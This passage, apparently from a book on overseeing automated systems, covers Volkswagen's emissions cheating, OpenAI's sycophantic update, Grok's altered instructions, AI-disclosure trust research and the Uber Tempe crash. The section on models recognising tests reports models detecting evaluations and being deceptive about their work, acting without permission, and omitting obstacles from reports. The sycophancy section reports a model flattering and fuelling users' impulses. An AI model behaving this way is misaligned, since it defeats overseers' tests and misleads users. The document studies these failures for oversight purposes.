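Removing the visible sign of a fault can still be right as a temporary measure. If a system is insulting customers, an instruction that stops most of the insults is worth adding immediately. The owner should keep the fault on its list of known faults until someone repairs the cause, and should warn supervisors that the usual sign has gone.

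### Evidence belongs to a version

Suppose the third insurer, which has an accurate system and no supervisor, tests its system on 300 randomly chosen claims and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of 300 correct decisions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the insurer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. After *n* cases without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. It works because the chance of *n* such cases at error rate *p* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

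A 1% error rate would mean 100 wrong decisions in 10,000 claims, and lowering the upper limit on the error rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. The limit also applies only to the version the insurer tested. If the insurer changes the system every month and tests 25 claims each time without finding an error, it will have 300 clean cases after a year, but only 25 for the version in use. The upper limit for that version is about 11%.

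Trying many versions until one passes also weakens the result. A version with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing a test of 300 claims by luck. If engineers produce 20 such versions and test each on fresh claims, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. Reusing the same 300 claims is worse, because engineers will correct the errors they have seen. The insurer should use *held-out* claims, which the people making the change never see, and record how many versions failed before one passed.

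A version of a system includes its instructions as well as its model. xAI sells businesses a Grok without the public bot's editorial instructions, and this product gave much more neutral answers than the public bot to the same political questions, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. Testing the business product would therefore be a poor way to predict the public bot's answers. Instructions that suit one model may not suit the next. OpenAI suggests that developers moving to GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released on 17 November 2026, reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because the model is already briefer by default (Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*).

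A system that searches the web can start behaving differently even if its owner does nothing. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched online and found a viral meme about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler".

Some evidence about a system can carry over to a new version. When the first insurer corrects its date reader, it can run both versions on the same 10,000 claims from last month. If 9,960 decisions are identical, what the insurer knew about those decisions still holds, and a colleague can recheck the other 40 in under three hours. If 35 of the changes correct an error and five introduce one, the number of errors falls from 200 to 170.

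This comparison is useful only if next month's claims resemble last month's. A dry month contains few flood claims, so it can't reveal a new fault in handling them. The insurer should start testing again when it retrains or replaces the model, rewrites instructions that apply to every claim, or uses the system for a new kind of claim. The case for MCAS as a high-speed function, for instance, did not cover the version that Boeing extended to low speeds. The insurer should also repeat its planted-error test if a change alters the kinds of error the system makes, because supervisors may not recognise the new ones.

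OpenAI now publishes separate safety documents for some updates. Its *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum for the 29 October 2026 update to its GPT-6 Luna model. The addendum makes it easier for outsiders to match test results to the version they are using.

### Volkswagen's two modes

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a clear case of an owner fitting a system's behaviour to the test. In 2006 the company's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, which was tightening its limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of polluting gases. Their supervisors realised that they could not both meet the limits and attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat the emissions test with software, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

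Regulators tested cars in a laboratory on a *dynamometer*, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. Each test followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised these schedules and switched the car into a mode that met the limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx). On the road, the software cut back the emission controls, and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount.

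Around 2012, hardware began to fail in some of the cars. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they added a check for steering wheel movement, since the wheel stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the change in existing cars during maintenance and told customers and regulators that it was an improvement.

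Some Volkswagen employees objected to the cheating in 2006, and a supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. Some employees later objected to the steering-wheel check as well. In 2012 two supervisors told engineers to destroy a document that explained the software. Volkswagen accepted these facts in its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

US rules allowed a manufacturer to use a function that varied the emission controls, in response to temperature or speed, for example, if it described the function to regulators and justified it, perhaps as protection for the engine. Volkswagen left its test detection out of the descriptions because it could not have sold the cars otherwise.

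Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) fitted three diesel cars with portable instruments and drove them on motorways, city streets and hills in California. California's air regulator also tested two of the cars, both Volkswagens, in its laboratory. The NOx limit was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

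| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Third car | Not tested | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on rural hills |

On the road, the first Volkswagen emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx as in the laboratory. A broken part was unlikely to be the cause, since the researchers had checked all three cars for fault codes. A cold engine could not be the cause either, because the engines were warm in the road tests, which should have lowered emissions.

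Thompson and colleagues cautioned that three cars were too few for conclusions about diesel cars in general. But even one car was enough to show that the laboratory test could be a bad guide to emissions on the road. On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres, the second Volkswagen averaged six times the emissions limit. But it stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady motorway speed, so a short test on a flat motorway might have missed the problem.

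When the regulators asked Volkswagen to explain the results, its employees spent more than a year blaming innocent technical problems and offering software and hardware "fixes" while hiding the cause. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation on 18 September 2015, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over about 590,000 cars. It also had to start testing its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment used to catch it.

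The insurer's regulator can make a similar comparison by giving the system 300 announced test claims and having somebody recheck 300 ordinary ones. Suppose the system gets every test claim right but six ordinary claims wrong. If errors were equally likely in both groups, all six would fall among the ordinary claims less than 2% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The test claims may simply have been easier, but the difference would give the regulator reason to investigate.

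### OpenAI's over-agreeable update

A system can also become fitted to its test without anyone intending to cheat. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI describes how this happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

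OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write responses, scoring the responses with several *reward signals* and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

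Some of the expert testers who tried the model before release said its behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but the company's release process had no test for it. The update did well in automated tests, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. OpenAI released it despite the testers' unease, and later said this had been the wrong decision.

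The trial was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI judges such trials partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well in a test that measures approval, even if its advice is bad. The automated tests did not measure sycophancy, so the testers' vague impressions were probably the best evidence OpenAI had. OpenAI has not published figures from the tests or the trial, so outsiders can't judge how strong the warnings were.

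OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt as a temporary measure to reduce the harm. On Monday it began repairing the problem by returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and its release notes gave few details about what had changed. Users who noticed the flattery could not easily connect it to a new version. The company has since promised to announce even subtle changes, explain their known limitations, add tests for sycophancy, and block a release over bad behaviour even when user trials look good. The last promise matters most because it allows testers' doubts to outweigh good trial results.

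An owner that combines four changes has to test the combination it will release, but not all 16 combinations. It should also keep the changes available separately so that it can find the cause if the combination fails.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

OpenAI knew about its change but misjudged the effect. xAI, by its own account, lost control of its chatbot's instructions at least three times in 2025.

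At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok's bot on the social network X. The bot began to bring up the widely disputed claim of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated questions. xAI said in a statement, reproduced by VentureBeat, that the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks to stop employees changing them without review, and have people monitor the bot day and night.

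xAI did not say who had made the change or how they had avoided review, so outsiders had to take its word that the change was unauthorised. It had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February, according to The Decoder (2025). If both explanations are true, xAI had left its instructions poorly protected for three months after the first warning.

The July incident had a different cause. On the night of 7 July, an update to other code brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours, and Grok posted antisemitic replies. xAI's staff tested variations of the instructions to find which lines were responsible, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, another to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human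 and be engaging. A reviewer might easily have approved the last two, but in a thread full of hate speech they led Grok to join in.

A deliberate change may also have contributed. Czopek (2025) reported in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* that over the preceding holiday weekend, xAI had told Grok in its public instructions not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

A published system prompt is incomplete if other code can add instructions, so publishing it may not prevent surprises as intended. An owner should log the model's version and the full text it receives when it answers, because reviewing a file of approved instructions will not reveal that the system is using something else.

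The published prompts still helped outsiders test xAI's changes. *The New York Times* put 41 political questions to Grok with system prompts that xAI had used at different times. By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, according to The Decoder, though its answers on social questions still leaned left. Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016 when given the May prompt, but named the left when given a July one. Musk had publicly promised to fix an earlier answer on that subject.

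Because the reporters changed only the prompt, they could attribute the shift to xAI's instructions. They could not reproduce everything users saw, since the bot on X also reads the surrounding thread. Even so, publishing dated instructions lets outsiders run such comparisons, which they could not do with only a company's assurance that it is committed to political neutrality.

### Models that recognise tests

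Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to detect a test, but AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use without anyone writing such code. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. According to Transformer, the testing organisation Apollo Research found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. This finding doesn't show that the model behaves worse outside tests, but good test results can't rule that out. Training a model against its monitor can similarly make the monitor less informative.

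Bad results are stronger evidence than good ones, as with supervisors who expect a test. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend (Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). It was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

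The same model was less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on a task when it met an obstacle, so a customer who tested only whether it finished its work would have called it an improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within the limits of a task (Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*).

OpenAI gave up a lot by cancelling a release shortly before launch, so the decision is fairly good evidence that the tests could change what it did. It is much weaker evidence about the models that passed. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's findings that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising tests. OpenAI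 deserves credit for disclosing the last two findings. But leaving out obstacles resembles the dishonesty that contributed to the cancellation of GPT-6.1, and outsiders could more easily compare the decisions to cancel that model and release GPT-6.2 Astra if OpenAI published its pass marks before testing.

### A procedure for changing a system

An owner can avoid many of these mistakes by settling six things before each change.

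| Step | What to settle | Example for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | The fault, its cause and the expected result | Correct the date reader, so that wrongful refusals of handwritten claims fall from 30 a month to under five |
| Approver | Someone who did not make the change and does not profit from it | The safety officer |
| Held-out tests | The cases and the pass mark | 300 claims that the engineers have not seen, 100 of them handwritten |
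| Staged release | The size of each stage and the result that stops it | 5% of claims for a month, stopping at 16 errors |
| Public note | What changed, when, and which earlier results no longer apply | A dated entry on the insurer's website and in the supervisors' briefing |
| Way back | How to restore the old version and find affected decisions | Return to the old version within an hour, then reopen the affected claims |

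The owner should write down the expected result before testing a change. Otherwise it can pick whichever figure improved and call the change a success.

xAI's review process showed that a rule requiring approval for each change is not enough, so the software should block any unapproved change from running. The approver should also ask testers about doubts they can't yet quantify, and answer each one in writing. At Volkswagen, engineers took their objections to supervisors who wanted the project to succeed. The insurer's engineers need to be able to take theirs straight to the safety officer.

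The held-out tests should check whether the system's old faults have returned and include at least one measure that nobody used in making the change. For OpenAI's April update, that measure could have been experts' ratings of the advice instead of users' approval. If an AI model can act on the owner's computers, the owner needs to run these tests before employees start using it. For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment test that can block even internal use.

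Five per cent of the first insurer's claims is 500 a month, which takes about 33 hours to recheck. If the insurer stops the trial at 16 errors, it will halt a new version whose error rate is still 2% about 5% of the time, and one whose rate has doubled to 4% about 85% of the time. At 4%, the trial would produce about 10 extra wrong decisions, compared with 200 if the insurer had released the new version for every claim. The insurer should choose the 500 claims at random, because a trial on easy claims would make the new version look better than it is.

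The public note can leave out sensitive details, such as the score that triggers a fraud check. But it should cover even changes that the insurer expects nobody to notice, because the insurer could be wrong, as OpenAI was when it expected its April update to be subtle.

When an emergency leaves no time for these steps, the safety officer should be able to approve a change at once, but only one that stops or restricts the system. The change should expire after a week unless it has passed the usual tests, so that a quick patch does not become permanent by default.

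To be able to return to the old version of the system, the insurer has to keep a complete copy, including its instructions and thresholds, and practise restoring it. Restoring the old version doesn't correct the decisions the new one has already made. The insurer can find those claims only if its log records which version decided each one.

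## How errors, hidden help and disclosure change people's trust

An insurer that publishes its error rate and announces every change gives customers better evidence for judging its system. They may still respond by trusting it too little, or continue to trust it too much. Researchers can't tell which just by asking people how they feel.

### Stated trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance matters because many studies measure only one. Researchers measure *stated trust* by asking people about it, and reliance by observing what people do. To tell whether that reliance is well calibrated, they also need to know which of the system's answers were right.

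Suppose the insurer's chatbot answers 100 questions about what a policy covers. It gets 20 wrong, including 18 of the 30 about floods. Customers who check the policy themselves find the right answer 60% of the time.

| What the insurer tells customers | What they do | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Customers who end up with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
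| Nothing | Accept everything | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| "The chatbot can make mistakes" | Check a quarter of the answers at random | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| "It gets most flood questions wrong" | Check all 30 flood answers | 68 | 2 | 86 |

The vague and specific warnings reduce reliance by a similar amount, but the specific one helps customers, while the vague one leaves them worse off than no warning. In a survey, customers' stated trust might fall by the same amount after either warning.

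People can also report less trust in a system while relying on it almost as much. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on 2,610 people who used an over-agreeable AI system. A label that disclosed only that the system was AI had no detectable effect on people's views of it. Labels that disclosed its sycophancy lowered moral trust by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and trust in its performance by 0.11, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced people. An owner who tracked only trust ratings would wrongly conclude that the labels had made users more careful.

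*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reports an experiment with 40 news readers. Their stated trust fell only when an article came with a detailed account of how AI had helped write it, but they checked sources more often after both short and detailed disclosures. With so few readers, this is only weak evidence that people can become more careful without reporting less trust.

Few of the studies below checked whether the advice people followed or rejected was correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) did, and found that 45.1% of a general-public sample and 44.4% of a sample from the US military academy at West Point failed to follow correct advice from an algorithm. In both groups, this was more common than accepting wrong advice. Some of these people may have been confident in their own first answer rather than distrustful of the algorithm.

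### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

People often abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms them. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to predict how well real business students had done, using their application data. A statistical model predicted the same outcomes. Before the main task, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see the results of 15 forecasts by the model, 15 of their own, both or neither. Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

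People who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it, including those who had just seen it outperform them. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. The same thing happened when 354 other people chose between the model's forecasts and somebody else's, so pride wasn't the only reason.

Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 participants, used a task in which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Again, participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, though the effect was weaker. Among those who had seen the model do better, the effect was statistically significant only in the larger study.

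Confidence ratings suggest a reason. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, by about 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations. Seeing a person's errors, which were larger, lowered confidence in that person in only one of the four. Dietvorst and colleagues call this pattern *algorithm aversion*.

People don't necessarily dislike algorithms from the start. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found in six experiments that laypeople followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is consistent with Dietvorst's findings, because most of his participants who knew nothing about the model's performance also chose the model. People may trust an untried system too much and then lose too much trust in it when it fails.

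### Giving people some control

Much of this aversion disappears when people can change the algorithm's answer. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict school students' percentile scores on a maths test. They told everyone that the algorithm was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose to use it, but 76% did when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

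The size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected whether people chose the model. In a second study of 816 people, 47% chose a model they couldn't adjust, 71% chose one they could adjust by 10 or by 5 percentiles, and 68% chose one they could adjust by only 2 percentiles. Participants who could adjust the model also made smaller errors, because more of them used it.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, also found that people were more likely to choose a model they could adjust. In their study of 280 people predicting hourly bike rentals, 73.9% chose the model when it was adjustable and 51.1% when it was fixed. Charts showing how the model worked made little difference; 63.9% of people chose the model with them and 60.2% without. People who saw the charts made slightly smaller errors, but the study was far too small to tell whether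 this was due to chance.

Although participants relied on the model more, most would have done better to use its forecasts unchanged. Those who could change the forecasts freely were off by 100 bikes on average, while the model alone was off by about 80. Of the 68 people who were more accurate than the model, 67 had access to its forecasts, so some of them were probably correcting real mistakes.

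An owner could abuse this result by adding a nearly powerless override button to a poor system. If people are as willing to use a forecast they can adjust by 2 percentiles as one they can adjust by 10, such a button might be enough to make them accept the system. These experiments can't show whether it would, because their models usually outperformed the participants, so relying on the models more nearly always improved results. An owner who adds a control to win acceptance should check that it also lets people fix important errors.

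### Apologies, denials, explanations and promises

After a system fails, its owner may try to regain trust by talking about the failure. Researchers usually study this with robots. In *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, for example, a robot handed participants the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. Depending on the group, it then apologised, made a promise, denied the error or stayed silent. Each group had 80 people, and another 80 worked with a robot that made no mistakes.

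Apologies, explanations and other verbal repairs do little to restore people's trust in robots. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan pooled 22 studies of such repairs, with 3,763 participants, and Esterwood said the overall effect was too small to be "practically meaningful" (Hindi, 2025, *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*). Apologies and explanations worked best. In an earlier experiment by the same two researchers, no strategy fully restored trust after three errors, according to the University of Michigan.

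Denial is a poor choice even among these weak repair strategies. The review *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reports that denial sometimes did worse than no repair attempt. In *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025), denial caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. Promises are risky because they can be broken. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that gave a general apology. An insurer should therefore not announce that a fault is fixed until tests on new cases have confirmed it.

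People also care whether a failure was a mistake or a decision. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), a partner led participants into a hazard and then explained either that it had failed to detect the threat or that it had chosen the fastest route despite the risk. Explaining the failure as an error repaired every aspect of trust the researchers measured, while explaining it as a choice restored belief in the partner's ability but not in its goodwill or integrity. Whether the partner was a human or a robot made no difference.

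Owners have a motive to present a decision as a mistake, because that explanation restores the most trust. Volkswagen's employees did this when they blamed technical problems for emissions that the company had designed into its cars. To tell a real mistake from a decision, outsiders need dated records of what the owner knew.

Most of this research treats recovered trust as a success, which is right only if the system deserves it. If the chatbot still gets most flood questions wrong, customers who return after a moving apology will get more wrong answers. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* argues for explaining a system's limits and when they apply, rather than offering a generic acknowledgement. Such an explanation may win back less trust overall, but it helps people judge when to rely on the system.

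### The penalty for admitting to AI

Disclosing AI use can reduce trust even when nothing has gone wrong. The best evidence comes from Schilke and Reimann (2025), *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*. In 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, including students, hiring managers and investors, people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. Trust fell by 16% for a professor who graded with AI, 18% for firms that disclosed it in their advertisements and 20% for graphic designers, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell slightly less among participants with a favourable view of technology.

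A later experiment and a replication supported one explanation for this. Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, found that disclosing AI use made a person's way of working seem less typical, the person less committed and the work less authentic, and that these impressions together lowered trust. They point out that people who follow disclosure rules are trusted less even when their work is just as good, which encourages others to hide their use of AI.

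These experiments measure trust in the person, but trust in the work may not change. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites an experiment in which readers thought less of a writer who had used AI but trusted the text as much as before. The effect of disclosure is also not always negative. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) reports that in advertising it was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The paper also notes that all the experiments it reviews used American, Dutch or British participants.

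We also can't tell whether a fall in trust improves calibration unless we know how good the work is. For example, whether students are right to trust a professor less for grading with AI depends on whether the AI grades more accurately than the professor.

Hiding the use of AI is risky, though. Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell most when somebody else revealed that a person had been secretly using AI. They suggest that disclosure may therefore be the better policy.

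### Discovering what an owner hid

Presto and nate kept the opposite secret by presenting human work as automation. Schilke and Reimann did not test that case, and only part of their result is likely to carry over. They attribute the disclosure penalty to people expecting human effort, so a customer who learns that a worker typed in the order might even be reassured. But if the secret were exposed rather than disclosed by the company, the customer would also learn that the company had misled them. People would probably still trust the orders but doubt everything the company said about its technology.

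An experiment could test this with three groups of customers. The first would be told nothing about the staff, the second would learn about them from the company, and the third would learn about them from a journalist. Researchers would then compare how the groups rated the company and how often they used the service.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested hidden motives more directly. It had people talk to an AI agent with an undisclosed incentive and showed one group which manipulative tactics the agent was using. That group rated the agent's good intentions lower (3.51 versus 5.02, a large difference of 0.84 standard deviations), and the agent shifted their beliefs significantly less. The sycophancy labels did not clearly reduce the AI's influence, possibly because they described a general tendency, while these warnings identified specific tactics.

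At the end, the researchers told both groups about the incentive. People who had seen the warnings still rated the agent's advice lower, by 0.34 to 0.51 standard deviations, so learning the truth afterwards had a different effect from learning it during the conversation. Trust in AI in general had fallen in both groups. Everyone had met the manipulative agent and learned the truth about it, so the study can't separate the effect of the manipulation from the effect of finding out. Either way, one owner's deception may make people warier of honest owners too.

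Hiding a failure is a choice, so the comparison of errors and choices suggests that an owner who does it would find it hard to repair its reputation for integrity. That comparison involved a partner on a risky mission, though, and may not apply to a company. Cruise's experience is consistent with it, because California suspended the company's driverless permits partly over what it had failed to tell officials. But the crash itself was serious, and a regulator suspending permits is different from customers losing trust.

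### Whether openness costs too much trust

Some owners argue that disclosure makes people reject useful systems. Their best evidence is the 2015 forecasting experiments, in which participants received accurate information about a superior model and then avoided it. If the hospital told patients about every bleed its scan-reading tool missed, some might likewise refuse the tool, even if radiologists miss more bleeds without it.

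The argument is weaker for other kinds of disclosure. In the sycophancy study, explicit warnings barely changed what people did. In the 2016 experiments, most people accepted a model whose average error they knew, as long as they could adjust it a little. Dietvorst and colleagues told every participant about the error, so we can't tell how many more would have accepted the model without that information. The results show that most people may still use a system after its owner admits to sizeable errors.

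Advocates of openness reply that trust kept by secrecy is misplaced and collapses when people discover the secret. Whether it is misplaced depends on what is hidden. Customers who don't know about the chatbot's flood errors trust it too much. But Tesla's redacted crash accounts mostly described other drivers' mistakes, so hiding them may have led people to trust its cars too little.

Schilke and Reimann's comparison lends some support to the prediction that trust would collapse, but this gives owners only a limited reason to be honest. An owner that cared only about its ratings would keep quiet if it thought discovery unlikely enough, as with hidden faults and fines.

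The better argument for disclosure is that people can use the information. A customer who wrongly believes that a policy covers floods loses money whether or not anyone exposes the insurer. A label that says only "AI" gives people little they can use and may reduce their goodwill toward the owner, while reporting isolated errors one after another can drive people away from a good system. Owners have reason to object to those two forms of disclosure, but not to telling people where a system fails, which can make them safer even if it lowers the system's ratings.

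### What a disclosure should contain

Reports of errors should include the total number of answers checked. Suppose a customer thinks a system is equally likely to be good, with 2% of its answers wrong, or bad, with 20% wrong. If the customer knows about only one answer, and it was wrong, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the system is bad from 50% to 91%. If the customer also learns that the other 14 answers in the same check were right, the probability falls to 37%, which is lower than it was before the check.

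A rate for the whole system isn't enough, because it can't tell customers which answers to check. An insurer might write something like this for its chatbot:

"If you ask about flood cover, check your policy or ring us, because the chatbot gets about 60% of these questions wrong, compared with about 3% of other questions. These figures come from 500 of November's 4,000 answers, which we picked at random and rechecked. Our staff wrote another 200 answers, which we left out. On 1 November we changed how the chatbot reads exclusions, so older figures no longer apply. We have not tested it on business policies."

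The notice opens with the failure customers can act on, then gives the rates, the amount of human help, the latest change and a gap in the testing. Admitting the gap matters because customers with a business policy might otherwise assume that the 3% applies to them. If the insurer knows how often its staff get the same questions wrong, it should include that too, since customers are choosing between the chatbot and a phone call. The comparison may not persuade everyone, since many of Dietvorst's participants still relied on their own judgment after seeing the model do better.

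In the study of 40 news readers, the detailed disclosure lowered trust ratings, but the short one was enough to make people check sources. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust*, however, cites focus groups that wanted more than a bare label when AI was used substantially. A short notice with a link to the full figures would serve both kinds of reader. The insurer should also avoid material that merely looks authoritative, because physicians found it much harder to reject wrong answers when citations seemed to support them.

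After an incident, the notice also has to cover the failure. *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures* lists steps that earlier research found may help restore trust: acknowledging what happened, finding the cause, admitting fault and harm, and accepting responsibility for the consequences. The insurer should also say what it has changed and which customers need to recheck an old answer.

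To test the notice, the insurer could show half of a group of volunteers the new wording and the other half the old label. Each volunteer would then see 20 past answers, ten of them wrong, and decide which to accept. Suppose people who see the old label accept 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. If those who see the new wording accept 88% and 40%, it has improved calibration. If they accept 60% and 50%, it has mostly made people more suspicious of all the answers, and the insurer should rewrite it.

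## Checking the owner from outside and assigning responsibility

The insurer's notice about its chatbot relies on 500 answers that the insurer picked, rechecked and counted itself. Customers can't tell whether the insurer picked the answers at random, or whether the staff who rechecked them could have lost a bonus over the result. Nearly all the evidence in a well-run oversight programme has this weakness, because the owner keeps the intervention log, writes the planted errors and sets the supervisor's caseload. Even an honest owner seldom tests for faults it hasn't thought of.

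### What an outside checker needs

An outside auditor needs raw records to redo the owner's count. With only a summary, the auditor can check the owner's arithmetic but can't see whether somebody left out the answers that staff wrote. The auditor also has to interview staff, who know which records exist and what they leave out. At Presto, executives had warned each other that the phrase "automation rate" was misleading, which no log of drive-through orders would have revealed. The auditor must also be free to publish, because a finding that the owner can suppress is no use to customers.

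Raw records can be incomplete, so the auditor should check them against cases from other sources, as a regulator can with incident reports. If the insurer's log contains every one of 100 claims that customers took to an ombudsman, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the log omits less than about 3% of such claims.

The checker's income should not depend on pleasing the owner. Good evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 plants. For about half, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor, a central fund paid a fixed fee, and other engineers remeasured some of the pollution. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant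 was within the pollution limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment made all three changes together, so it can't show how much each one mattered.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the six seconds before the crash.

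| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down toward the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
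| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The software had tracked her throughout, but it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Its design also made no allowance for jaywalkers, although Uber's operator training simulated them with motorised dummies.

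Uber had programmed its software to wait a second before braking hard, in case the danger was a false alarm, without warning the operator during that second. If the hardest braking the software allowed could no longer prevent a collision, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, because the two radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize between conflicting commands.

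Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Its standard system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, re-created the crash with a dummy and found that a standard car avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. By December 2018 Uber had changed its radar frequency and agreed with Volvo on which system's commands should take priority, so both technical obstacles were solvable.

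The operator's phone was streaming a television programme for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down at the console, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds on the same road. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react in time to prevent the crash.

A camera recorded the operator, so Uber could have found out how she worked. Ten random frames from that trip would have had about a 98% chance (1 − 0.66¹⁰) of including at least one that showed her looking down. But supervisors rarely reviewed the video, usually only after somebody reported a violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed hers. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and received a performance award. About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second person in each car, which let it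 run more cars.

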